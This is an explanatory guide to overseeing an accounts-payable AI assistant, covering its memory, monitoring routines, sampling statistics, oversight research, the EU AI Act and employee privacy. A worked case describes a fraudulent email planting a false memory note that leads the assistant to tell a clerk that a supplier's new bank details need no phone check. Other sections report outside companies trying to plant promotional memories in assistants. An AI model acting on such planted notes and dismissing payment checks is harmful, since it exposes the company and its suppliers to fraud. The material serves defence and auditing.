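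Memory entries are separate from the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. Storing an entry doesn't change the weights, so once somebody deletes the entry and every copy of it, later runs no longer receive it. Deleting it does not undo any training a provider has already done on the same text. OpenAI may train on consumers' memories unless they opt out, but not on content from Team and Enterprise customers, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

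### A debug view for one entry

Suppose a cleaning firm, supplier 3184, phones on 1 December to ask why nobody has paid its invoice. The accounting system shows a payment of $4,100, but to an account the firm doesn't recognise. A clerk searches the assistant's memory for the supplier's number and finds one entry:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | "Supplier 3184: new bank details need no check" |
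| Source | Email M-7714 |
| Author | AP assistant, in run R-31207 |
| Written | 16 November, 10:12 |
| Scope | Every run of the AP assistant |
| Expiry | None |
| Read by | R-36188 (23 November); R-38402 (25 November) |

The text alone would tell the clerk that something is wrong, but not where it came from or what it has affected.

The author field should distinguish people from software. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a history that records which user, access key, service account or session made each change. If the agent made the change, the history records the session but not the person who started it, so an investigator has to look that person up separately. The source needs its own field because the assistant can write a note that repeats a stranger's claim.

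An entry's scope shows how far an error in it can spread. Several agents can share one store, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, so a false entry written by one can mislead the others. An expiry date limits how long the error lasts. A note about a supplier's Christmas closure should expire in January, and any note that relaxes a check needs an early expiry date, if the company allows such notes at all.

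The software can list the runs that read a memory entry if the run log records reads. In Managed Agents, reads and writes appear among the session's events as tool calls. If the software inserts memories itself, it has to log which ones.

### Tracing and removing the false note

The head of accounts payable first holds all unreleased payments to the unfamiliar account. The security team exports the entry and its history before anyone deletes it, because both are evidence.

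The source field leads to email M-7714, which came from an address resembling the cleaning firm's. The sender wrote that new bank details would follow and that the company's finance department had already verified them, although nobody had. The assistant stored the sender's claim as a note of its own.

A week later, the fraudster sent a copy of a real invoice with the new account number. As the approval rule required, the software held the bank account change for a clerk. But the assistant had read its note and wrote in its explanation that this supplier's details needed no check. The clerk believed the explanation and approved the change without phoning.

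The team then looks for every affected run. The memory view lists two, but a search of the accounting system for payments to the new account finds a third:

| Run | Read the note? | What happened | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-36188 | Yes | Account changed; $4,100 paid | Restore the old account; ask the bank to recall the money |
| R-38402 | Yes | Assistant emailed the supplier about a missing order number | None |
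| R-41240 | No | $3,800 payment prepared for a genuine invoice without bank details | Cancel it and prepare it again |

The third run took the account number from the supplier record, which the first run had changed, rather than from the false note. An investigation that checked only the runs that read the note would have missed $3,800, so staff should also trace each change those runs made in other systems.

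Next, the team deletes the note and searches the remaining memory for the supplier's number, the new account number and anything else from the same email. It finds a monthly summary that includes "bank change for 3184 verified" and corrects it. The assistant may be writing to memory at the same time. Anthropic's service lets an editor apply a correction only if the entry hasn't changed since the editor read it, which prevents one from overwriting the other's work.

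To test the repair, staff replay the invoice of 23 November in a test system. They run it ten times with the false note and ten times with a harmless note in its place, because a model may respond differently each time. If the assistant dismisses the phone check in its explanation in eight of the first ten runs and in none of the others, the false note was probably the cause. If it does so in both sets of runs, the team should look for a remaining copy of the note or a fault in the instructions.

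Finally, staff confirm the old account number by phone, restore it, and pay the cleaning firm what it is owed, whether or not the bank recovers the $4,100.

Deleting the note doesn't stop the assistant from storing another like it. In a 22 June post on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) recommends enforcing memory access and isolation outside the model. The phone check belongs outside the model too, like the approval rule. The software can refuse to apply a change of bank account until a clerk has entered the time of the call and the number dialled. A clerk could still enter details of a call that never happened, but would have to do so deliberately.

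The company can also restrict who writes to memory. Anthropic's stores allow reading and writing by default, and Anthropic warns that a successful prompt injection could write malicious content that later sessions treat as trusted. It recommends read-only access for reference material and for any store the agent doesn't need to change. The accounts-payable assistant could read supplier notes that clerks maintain. It could no longer save on its own that a supplier bills freight separately, but it could propose the note for a clerk to accept.

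### Entries that the assistant gets wrong

ChatGPT creates most of its memories without users explicitly asking it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from people who donated the data they had obtained from OpenAI. The researchers searched the messages that triggered the entries for words such as "remember" and "store", and found an explicit request for only 84 entries, or 4 per cent.

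What the user had written directly supported 84 per cent of the entries. The other 16 per cent, about 330 entries, may include some reasonable inferences. But an inference can look exactly like a fact in a list of memories, which is a good reason to show the source beside each entry.

An entry can also be misleading when it starts from something the user said. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what five models store after a passing remark in a chat about something else, such as a dinner menu or a parking form. After the remark, 78 to 100 per cent of each model's notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with 0 to 5 per cent after the same chat without it. The models had recorded a passing comment as a lasting trait. An accounts-payable assistant might do the same when a clerk writes "no need to phone again" about one invoice.

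The study then measured how often later answers left out important information. With notes from the chat that contained the remark, all five models did this more often, by 3 to 14 percentage points, although the smallest rise was not statistically significant. Some of the increase was unrelated to the remark, since Gemini's share of such answers also rose from 16 per cent in the baseline to 27 per cent after the chat without the remark. The remark had a clear additional effect only for DeepSeek, where it added 8 points.

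This is why the replay test above uses a harmless note instead of an empty memory. With an empty memory, staff might blame the false note for an effect that any stored note would have had. The result also shows that a "read by" field is limited to establishing that the model was given an entry. Only a comparison of this kind gives good evidence that the entry changed the output.

### Entries planted by outsiders

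Companies already try to influence what other people's assistants remember. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. Each was meant to make an assistant store a promotional claim, such as that a company was a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health, and one was a security vendor.

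Microsoft counted attempts to plant entries in assistants' memories, whether or not they succeeded. The effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier. The figures are therefore evidence that outsiders are interested in planting entries, but they don't measure how many assistants hold one. An assistant that compares suppliers' offers would be an obvious target. A planted preference would be harder to notice than a false account number, because a supplier would complain about a missing payment.

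A planted memory entry can take effect days later, in a conversation about something else. Microsoft noted in a June post that this makes an investigation harder, and described two checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Filters look for malicious instructions before the software writes anything to memory, and a second check compares an explicit request to store something with what the user intended. Neither can establish whether a plausible statement is true, such as "Supplier 3184 has verified its new account," which contains no instruction for the filters to detect.

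### What current products let people see and change

| Product | Where an entry applies | What administrators can do | What the logs record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workspace agents | One user in ChatGPT, or one Slack channel | Export memory events | Reads, writes and deletions |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | One user | Search, export and delete entries | Updates |
| Claude chat and Cowork | One user, with separate memory for projects | Switch memory off, but not view a member's entries | Changes to the organisation's setting, not members' edits |
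| Claude Managed Agents | Every session with the store attached | Read, edit, delete and restore entries | Every change and its author; reads as tool calls |

OpenAI keeps a workspace agent's memory from ChatGPT separate from its memory from Slack. If an accounts-payable assistant learns something false from a clerk in ChatGPT, correcting it in the Slack channel won't correct it for the clerk in ChatGPT. The data OpenAI stores about memory events includes "memory paths/actions", so an auditor should create a test memory and check whether the exported event also contains the memory's text.

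When an employee joins a ChatGPT Business workspace and chooses to merge a personal account with it, the account's memories move too. OpenAI states that nobody can reverse the merger. An employee who once told ChatGPT about an illness may not expect the workspace to include that memory.

Copilot stores its memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Users can view and remove saved memories, and administrators can delete them with Microsoft's tools, but they cannot control what kinds of information Copilot adds. Microsoft's documents conflict on logging. According to its FAQ for administrators, memory actions create no audit entries in Purview, its compliance software, but the June post describes audit records of memory updates that security staff can search in Defender and Sentinel. The June post is probably more current, but an administrator can check by changing a test memory and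 searching for the event.

Older versions of a Copilot memory are harder to obtain. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed retention and version history for memory as still in development. An updated notice from Microsoft (2025) scheduled the general release of memory based on chat history for mid-September, so some companies may have had the feature before they could keep its history.

In Claude's chat and Cowork apps, individual members have most of the control over memory. They can read, edit and delete each of their topics, which an organisation's owners cannot view or edit, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude never saves financial account numbers, even on request. This would keep a fraudster's account number out of memory, but would not block a note that the number needs no check. Switching memory off for the whole organisation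 is a poor response to a false entry because it stops Claude from using the entry but doesn't delete it, and members can't view or delete their entries until an owner switches memory on again.

Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack, has one shared memory for a workspace's public channels and a separate one for each private channel, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*. Anyone in a channel can correct its memory by telling Claude, but they can also add a false entry the same way. Administrators can view the memory files, but only an owner can edit or delete them directly.

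Slackbot, the assistant in Salesforce's Slack, generates memories from conversations by default. Users can view, edit and remove them or turn the feature off, according to Slack. They can also import memories from ChatGPT or Claude, so an entry deleted in one product may still exist in another.

Companies sometimes have to search an assistant's memory for a lawsuit or investigation, a process called eDiscovery. Microsoft's tools can find saved and inferred memories, but not custom instructions, which the user has to export. Copilot's memories have the same internal type as the user's contacts, so an investigator who exports everything of that type has to pick out the memory folder. OpenAI's compliance interface has covered memories since July 2024 and connects to outside eDiscovery products (OpenAI, *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, 2024). Anthropic includes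 Claude's memories in data exports, so someone who can read an export may see entries that owners can't open in the settings.

### Whether people use the controls

Many people don't find the memory settings when they need them. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 15 people to imagine they had shared something with an assistant that they didn't want it to remember. Three found the memory settings, seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. All 15 had wanted an AI system to forget something before, so people who have never thought about memory might do worse.

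Asking an assistant to forget something can work, but its confirmation is weak evidence that it did. One participant asked it to forget a phone number and, after it confirmed, asked for the number. The assistant said it did not remember, but the participant did not believe this because the number was still visible in the chat. Others deleted both the memory and the conversation and were still unsure whether the information was gone. A clerk who tells the accounts-payable assistant to forget a note should therefore check the software's list of entries rather than rely on the assistant's confirmation.

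Xu and colleagues also tested a way to prevent unwanted entries. Participants chose categories such as health or finances in advance, and the software kept any conversation in those categories out of memory. Twelve of the 15 found this system's behaviour easier to understand than ordinary memory settings, and the median trust rating rose from 3 to 4. Mental effort did not fall significantly. Some participants thought excluding a whole conversation because of one sentence was too blunt.

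A finance department could use the same idea to keep statements about payment checks out of memory, but it would still need to review the entries. In a test on 1,300 messages, the best of four models recognised 94 per cent of the cases that belonged in a category. At that rate, about one forbidden statement in 18 would still reach memory. About a third of the category labels the model assigned were also wrong.

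### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a conversation usually does not delete the memories that came from it. This is true of ChatGPT, Claude and saved memories in Copilot. Microsoft promises to delete details that Copilot infers from chat history within seven days once the user has deleted every chat that contains the information.

The reverse problem occurs when an entry is gone but its source remains. Xu and colleagues report that Gemini users may have to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app the information came from, because either can keep supplying it. According to itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, users can delete a Copilot memory based on an email or message only by deleting the original. In the cleaning firm's case, that message would be the main evidence of fraud, so the security team would have to preserve a copy first.

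Claude Managed Agents keeps earlier versions of a memory entry after someone deletes it, so that staff can restore a useful note or examine a false one. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days and the most recent ones for longer, so a company that needs an older history has to export it. An agent can also condense a memory store into a new one and leave the original unchanged. If staff correct a false note in only one of the two stores, it may return when somebody attaches the other.

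### Personal data, access and erasure

An administrator who can read an assistant's memory to find false entries can also read personal information about people. Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28 per cent of the ChatGPT entries and especially sensitive data, most often about health, in 7 per cent. More than half of the entries contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the entries, and its labels matched people's only 74 per cent of the time on average. The entries also came from private accounts, but employees discuss personal matters at work too. A company can reduce the intrusion by letting investigators search for a supplier or a run without opening everything else, and by logging each time they read an entry.

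The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, which is how Dash and colleagues' participants got their ChatGPT records. The right covers memory entries as well as conversations. An entry about the cleaning firm's invoices may contain no personal data, but "Ms Nowak at 3184 answers slowly" does. So does "the contact at 3184 answers slowly" if the company can tell who the contact is. A search for Ms Nowak's name would miss that last entry, so staff should also search for the supplier's number and look at entries from emails she sent.

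The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected and, in many cases, a right to erasure. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as when the company needs the data for a legal claim. Xu and colleagues point out that these rules don't specify how software should decide what enters an assistant's memory.

A request for erasure can conflict with the need for a reliable history. Anthropic handles this with redaction, which removes the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed the entry and when. Staff can't redact the current version, so they have to replace or delete the entry first. They then have to find the same text in summaries, search indexes, run logs and exports, each of which may have its own owner and deletion date.

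## Continuous monitoring by staff

The false note about the cleaning firm was in the assistant's memory for a week before it did the company any harm. It was visible in the memory view throughout, but nobody was responsible for checking there.

### A working routine

Each check in the routine below has a time and an owner. The routine is for a company that releases its payments in one batch at four o'clock.

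| When | What to check | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | Waiting approval requests; tool calls and unfinished invoices in the past hour | Clerk on duty |
| Every day before four | Every new bank account and first payment; invoices received against invoices accounted for; new memory entries; a sample of other runs | Both clerks |
| Every week | Bank account changes in the accounting system against the run log; changes to tools, permissions and owners; what became of each reported fault | Administrator and head of accounts payable |
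| After each change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions | Fixed test requests; one forbidden and one permitted action; the first 59 live runs | Administrator tests; head of accounts payable decides |
| Every quarter | Whether people did these checks; phone records behind a few approvals | Auditor |

In the daily check, each clerk reads the bank account changes that the other approved.

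The hourly check takes a couple of minutes if the clerk knows which numbers to act on. For example, the clerk might investigate whenever there are five or more unfinished invoices in an hour. At an average of ten per eight-hour day, or 1.25 an hour, this would happen by chance about once in 14 working days, assuming unfinished invoices occur independently and at a steady rate. On a day with thirty, there is about a 96 per cent chance that the clerk would investigate at least once.

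Emails also arrive at night and trigger runs when no clerk is there. The company can let the assistant match invoices overnight and hold everything else until morning.

### After a change

The configuration history records changes the company makes, but a new model from the provider may appear only in the log field that shows which model answered. A simple rule should therefore alert the administrator when the model name in that field changes.

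The administrator runs the fixed test requests, then tries one action the new permissions should forbid and one they should allow. Trying only the forbidden action would miss a connector that has stopped working altogether.

Staff then read the first 59 live runs, because a fault that affects 5 per cent of runs has just under a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of appearing in none of them. The reading takes about four hours at four minutes per run, roughly how long people took to find an error in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. The assistant would process 59 invoices in half an hour, so a bad version could do most of its damage before anyone had read far. Sending the new version only one invoice in ten slows it to about 12 an hour, which a reader can keep up with.

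This check detects a badly broken version but not a rare fault. The administrator should also keep the previous instructions and permissions so that the company can restore them. The company may not be able to restore the previous model if the provider has withdrawn it.

### Who may stop the assistant

| Step | Who may take it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the assistant | Any clerk, without asking | All its runs, before their next tool call |
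| Hide one tool | Administrator or head of accounts payable | One kind of action, such as bank account changes |
| Withdraw a connector | Security team or administrator | Every assistant that uses those credentials |
| Reverse an action | A clerk, with a second clerk for bank details | Further harm from that action |
| Restart | Head of accounts payable, once somebody has found the cause | |

Pausing the assistant should be easier than restarting it because a mistaken pause does little harm. The assistant handles 125 invoices an hour, and an invoice due in 30 days can safely wait an hour. Clerks will hesitate to pause it if they expect a reprimand for a false alarm, so the head of accounts payable should tell them in advance that they won't be reprimanded.

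Withdrawing a connector is more drastic and may take effect more slowly than people expect. Some applications keep accepting an access token (a temporary credential) until it expires, even after an administrator has revoked the permission behind it. The security team can measure the delay by withdrawing the connector in a test system and noting when the last call succeeds.

The company should record these powers and name the people who hold them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It calls for evidence of a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next.

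### Actions that nobody can take back

Pausing the assistant leaves its earlier actions in place, and staff can undo only some of them.

| Action | What staff can do later | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a payment | Cancel it before release | Nothing |
| Edit a supplier's address | Restore the old one | Letters already sent |
| Change a bank account | Restore the old number | Payments made in between |
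| Store a memory entry | Delete it and its copies | Actions in runs that read it |
| Email a supplier | Send a correction | Whatever the supplier has read, copied or acted on |
| Release a payment (a person does this) | Ask the bank to recall it | The loss, if the recipient has moved the money |

An email that contains another supplier's prices cannot be undone once somebody reads it. Payments are often irreversible too. An instant payment in euros reaches the recipient's account within ten seconds, and a fraudster can move the money on before anybody asks for it back.

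A delay can keep an action reversible for longer. Because payments wait for the four o'clock batch, a clerk who finds a forged invoice at three can cancel the payment. If the company released each payment as soon as the assistant had prepared it, the clerk would find the forgery too late to cancel. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes can also help, but only if a person or a program checks them in that time.

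Reversals can do harm too. If staff restore the whole supplier database from last night's backup, they also erase every legitimate change colleagues have made since. It's safer to reverse individual changes, using the old and new values recorded in the run log.

### What a random sample can show

If staff read 300 runs chosen at random and find no faults, the 95 per cent upper bound on the fault rate is about 1 per cent. When a share p of all runs is faulty, the probability of finding no faults in the sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent. Statisticians use the "rule of three" as a shortcut, which puts the bound at roughly 3/n when n runs contain no faults.

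A rate just below 1 per cent would still mean almost ten bad invoices a day. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, or one a day, the 300-run sample has a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing no bad runs. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the sample would need 2,995 runs, which would take staff about 200 hours to read.

These figures also depend on the reader recognising every fault. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. If clerks miss the same share, finding no faults in 300 runs implies only that the fault rate is below about 1.8 per cent. They would also have an 85 per cent chance of overlooking, in those runs, a fault that occurs in 0.1 per cent of runs.

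The dates of the runs also matter. Three hundred runs spread over three months show the average for that period but very little about a fault that began yesterday.

### Reading the risky runs first

As with missed refusals, clerks can find far more faults in the same time by reading a larger share of the risky runs. Suppose there is one bad run a day on average, or 20 in a month of 20 working days, and that readers recognise each one they see:

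| Kind of run | Runs per day | Share read | Bad runs per month | Found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bank account or first payment | 20 | All | 6 | 6 |
| Mismatched amount, email to supplier or repeated call | 80 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Routine | 900 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.04 |

Staff read 37 runs a day and find about seven of the 20 bad runs in a month. If they chose the same number of runs purely at random, they would find 0.74 on average.

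To estimate the total number of bad runs, staff count each one found in the middle group as ten and each one found in the routine group as 100. The estimate is right on average but varies widely from month to month, because the routine group adds nothing in most months and a single bad run found there adds 100.

Reading routine runs is worthwhile even though it finds a fault only about once in two years, because staff chose the groups by guessing where the faults are, and the routine sample is the only check on that guess. The check is weak. If the 180 routine runs read in a month contain no fault, the upper bound on the fault rate is still about 1.7 per cent, or 300 of the month's 18,000 routine runs. A company that wants more assurance should add automatic checks that cover every routine run, such as comparing each payment with its purchase order.

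Auditors often weight a sample by money. In monetary-unit sampling, every dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $20,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be picked as a $2,000 one. This works well for finding large single errors, but it could miss a fraud made up of many small invoices. Whatever the weights, the software should choose runs for review unpredictably, so that a dishonest employee can't learn which payments won't be checked.

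### Why most alarms are false

An automatic monitor can examine every run, but rare faults make its alarms hard to use. Let p be the share of bad runs, d the share of them that set off the alarm, and f the share of good runs that set it off wrongly. The probability that an alarm is real is:

P(bad | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With one bad run in 1,000, an alarm that catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent gives 0.9 true alarms and about 20 false ones a day. That is 22 false alarms for each true one, and the probability that any given alarm is real is 4.3 per cent. Improving the catch rate to 100 per cent would hardly change this. Reducing the false alarms would:

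| Good runs wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.1 |

The table keeps the catch rate at 90 per cent, whereas a stricter setting usually lowers it.

Reading every alarm may be worthwhile even in the first row. At four minutes each, 21 alarms take 84 minutes, which costs $84 if a clerk is paid $60 an hour. If a bad run costs $2,000, catching every real fault would save up to $1,800 a day, so the reading pays for itself even if the clerk recognises only one real fault in 20. Approval fatigue is the larger danger, because a clerk who dismisses every alarm unread is right about 96 per cent of the time.

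Staff can make false alarms less tiring. If one supplier's odd invoice layout sets off a dozen alarms, the software should show them as one. Alarms from exact rules, such as a bank account change without an approval, are nearly always real and belong in a separate list. Each alarm, like an escalated request, should include its reason.

Reading 37 sampled runs and 21 alarms takes almost four hours a day. The two clerks already spend nearly 11 of their combined 16 hours on approval requests, so the two tasks together leave about an hour and a half for everything else, including the invoices the assistant could not finish. A company that adopts this routine probably has to add staff or cut the number of approval requests.

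### Oversight as a job

People who used to do a task themselves tend to keep doing it when their job changes to overseeing an AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee a system that had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most still began regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had led them back to old grading habits.

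The participants then designed their own screens on paper. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test and kept only a button for finishing the task. All four added ways to sort or group the tests so that an overseer could concentrate on the important ones. A payables clerk who used to enter invoices by hand could easily start re-entering the day's sample. A screen for sampled runs might therefore offer "report a fault" and no "accept". Each bank account change in the approval queue, however, needs a decision.

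One participant looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Clerks might also do better with a concrete aim, such as finding suppliers who would otherwise go unpaid, than with an instruction to "review 37 runs".

Over a longer period, reviewers can become bored and doubt that their work has any effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. Each week, every tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on how it should have behaved. The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". They also couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the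 comments before acting on them, so he or she used them to change the assistant only once, in week 9.

In the same week, the researchers added new features to the tutors' screen. The tutors valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastering the task, and the other reported no change. They still doubted whether the comments mattered. The tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks, there was no comparison group, and nobody measured whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. For a payables department, the easiest lesson to apply is probably to tell clerks each week what happened to every fault they reported.

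The tutors also contradicted one another, and one noticed that they had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or reveal disagreement about it, but that somebody has to decide what the assistant should do. For example, until the head of accounts payable sets a rule, one clerk may report a fault when the assistant emails a supplier over a one-cent difference, and another may not.

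Better software can at least shorten the reading. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, a dashboard that separates an agent's reasoning from its tool calls and shows how long each step took. Eight people answered questions about two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an ordinary dashboard. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93 per cent correctly instead of 80. One score of 50 per cent lowered the average for the ordinary dashboard, so the gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in accuracy.

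Quiz participants knew what to look for and had guidance on where to find it. An auditor who wants to know when the assistant changed an account is in a similar position. A clerk reading a sampled run, however, doesn't know whether it contains a fault, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned display did not help people catch more errors in that task.

### The risk of false assurance

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and the evidence suggested that they mostly can't. The policies then make a faulty system look acceptable because a person is in charge of it, and allow agencies and vendors to shift the blame for its errors to that person. Green would instead require an agency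 to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which an organisation can change. Sterz and colleagues, whose account Faas and colleagues adopted for the grading workshops, hold that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. A clerk with a plain prompt and 15 seconds per request lacks at least the necessary knowledge. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions that guard against this, for example by having several people decide together.

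These replies defend oversight only where somebody has created the right conditions, which concedes much of Green's point. They differ from Green mainly on whether creating those conditions is realistic. The experiments on approval screens support both sides. The coding testers' low catch rate is the kind of failure Green describes, while the gain from a better screen shows how much the conditions matter.

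Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on benefits or bail, where people may disagree about the right answer even afterwards. A payables department usually finds out whether a bank account was genuine, so it can measure how often its reviewers are right. The auditor could plant a few harmless test requests in the queue each month and count how many the clerks stop. If the clerks approve most of them, the company knows its approval rule isn't protecting it, and it can improve the screen or take the tool away from the assistant.

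### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains rules on logging and human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in regulated products, covered by Annex I, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Matching supplier invoices is not on that list, so the accounts-payable assistant is probably outside these rules. This does not depend on having a person approve its actions, because human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

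Under the Act, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A company that builds an assistant for its own use can be both.

| Article | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
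| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must identify the people who verified a result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Logs that follow OpenAI's field list for agents can have this gap, because the list has no separate field for the person who approved an action.

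Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. For an invoice run, a safe state might mean the software finishes or cancels the current call and leaves no half-edited supplier record. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest requirement, since a clerk can know about the bias and still have too little time to check a request.

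The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also tell the provider immediately about any serious incident. The deployer therefore needs someone with the power to pause the system and a list of whom to notify.

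Six months is the minimum time to keep logs, and the right period depends on what the system is for. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for only 30 days, so a deployer would need to keep its own copies. Data-protection law may require a shorter or more limited record.

None of these four articles applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the Annex III rules were due to start, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late, and most of the standards are still unfinished.

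### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

The United States has no equivalent federal rules, but its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied the subject. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) draws on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. It collects unsolved problems and does not prescribe a routine. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, these problems include logs scattered across different systems, performance that declines too gradually to notice, and a shortage of accepted standards for monitoring tools. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance, so a company that has to set its own schedule of checks is not unusual.

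Singapore's guidance is more specific. Its government launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by MDDI, the country's digital ministry. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises two recommendations that affect daily work. Organisations should define when an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and should regularly audit whether human oversight still works. Such audits would partly address Green's objection, because they check whether reviewers are effective. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added case studies and practices on automation bias and on agents from other companies.

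### What logs reveal about employees

Logs that record what an assistant did also record what employees did. The entry for run R-20418 contains a clerk's name, the time they approved a change, to the second, and a comment. From 80 such entries a day, a manager could work out how fast each clerk decides, when they take breaks, how often they reject requests and which days they miss. Logs of employees' chats with an assistant can reveal much more, including health worries or plans to leave.

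Faas and colleagues point to a conflict here, since overseeing an AI that talks with people means reading what those people wrote. In their study, tutors saw the conversations without students' names. Students knew in advance that tutors would review the conversations, and they could opt out. Employees often cannot opt out of a system they need for their work.

The GDPR applies to these records because they concern identifiable people. An employer needs a specific purpose, may collect only what that purpose requires, must tell employees what it collects and why, and may not keep the data longer than necessary. Preventing payment fraud, for example, is a strong reason to log who approved a new bank account, but it doesn't justify ranking clerks by speed. Consent is rarely a good legal basis, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. If monitoring is likely to create a high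 risk for employees, the employer must assess the effects on them before monitoring starts.

Employment and human-rights law also limit monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of an engineer whose employer had dismissed him after reading his personal messages on a work account. The court found a violation of his right to private life because the national courts had not properly examined, among other things, whether he had been told about the monitoring and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a right to co-decide on technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A German payables department may therefore need the council's agreement before switching on a log that includes clerks' names.

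The AI Act becomes relevant if an AI system uses the logs to judge the staff. The European Commission's *Employment* classifies a system as high-risk if it scores a law firm's associates by their speed and responsiveness and allocates work by that score. A system that tracks parcels and alerts only the employee in charge to a deviation is not high-risk, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. A monitor that flags a suspicious payment to the clerk in charge resembles the parcel system. If the company lets an AI rank its clerks by decisions per hour and assign shifts accordingly, that system is probably high-risk, and from December 2027 the company would have to inform the clerks and their representatives before using it.

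A company can make monitoring less intrusive without losing its evidence. The dashboard can show the department's catch rate and waiting times without names. It can reveal who made a decision only when two people open an investigation, and log their access. It can also delete the exact timing of ordinary decisions after a few months, while keeping approvals of bank accounts for as long as they are needed for the accounts.

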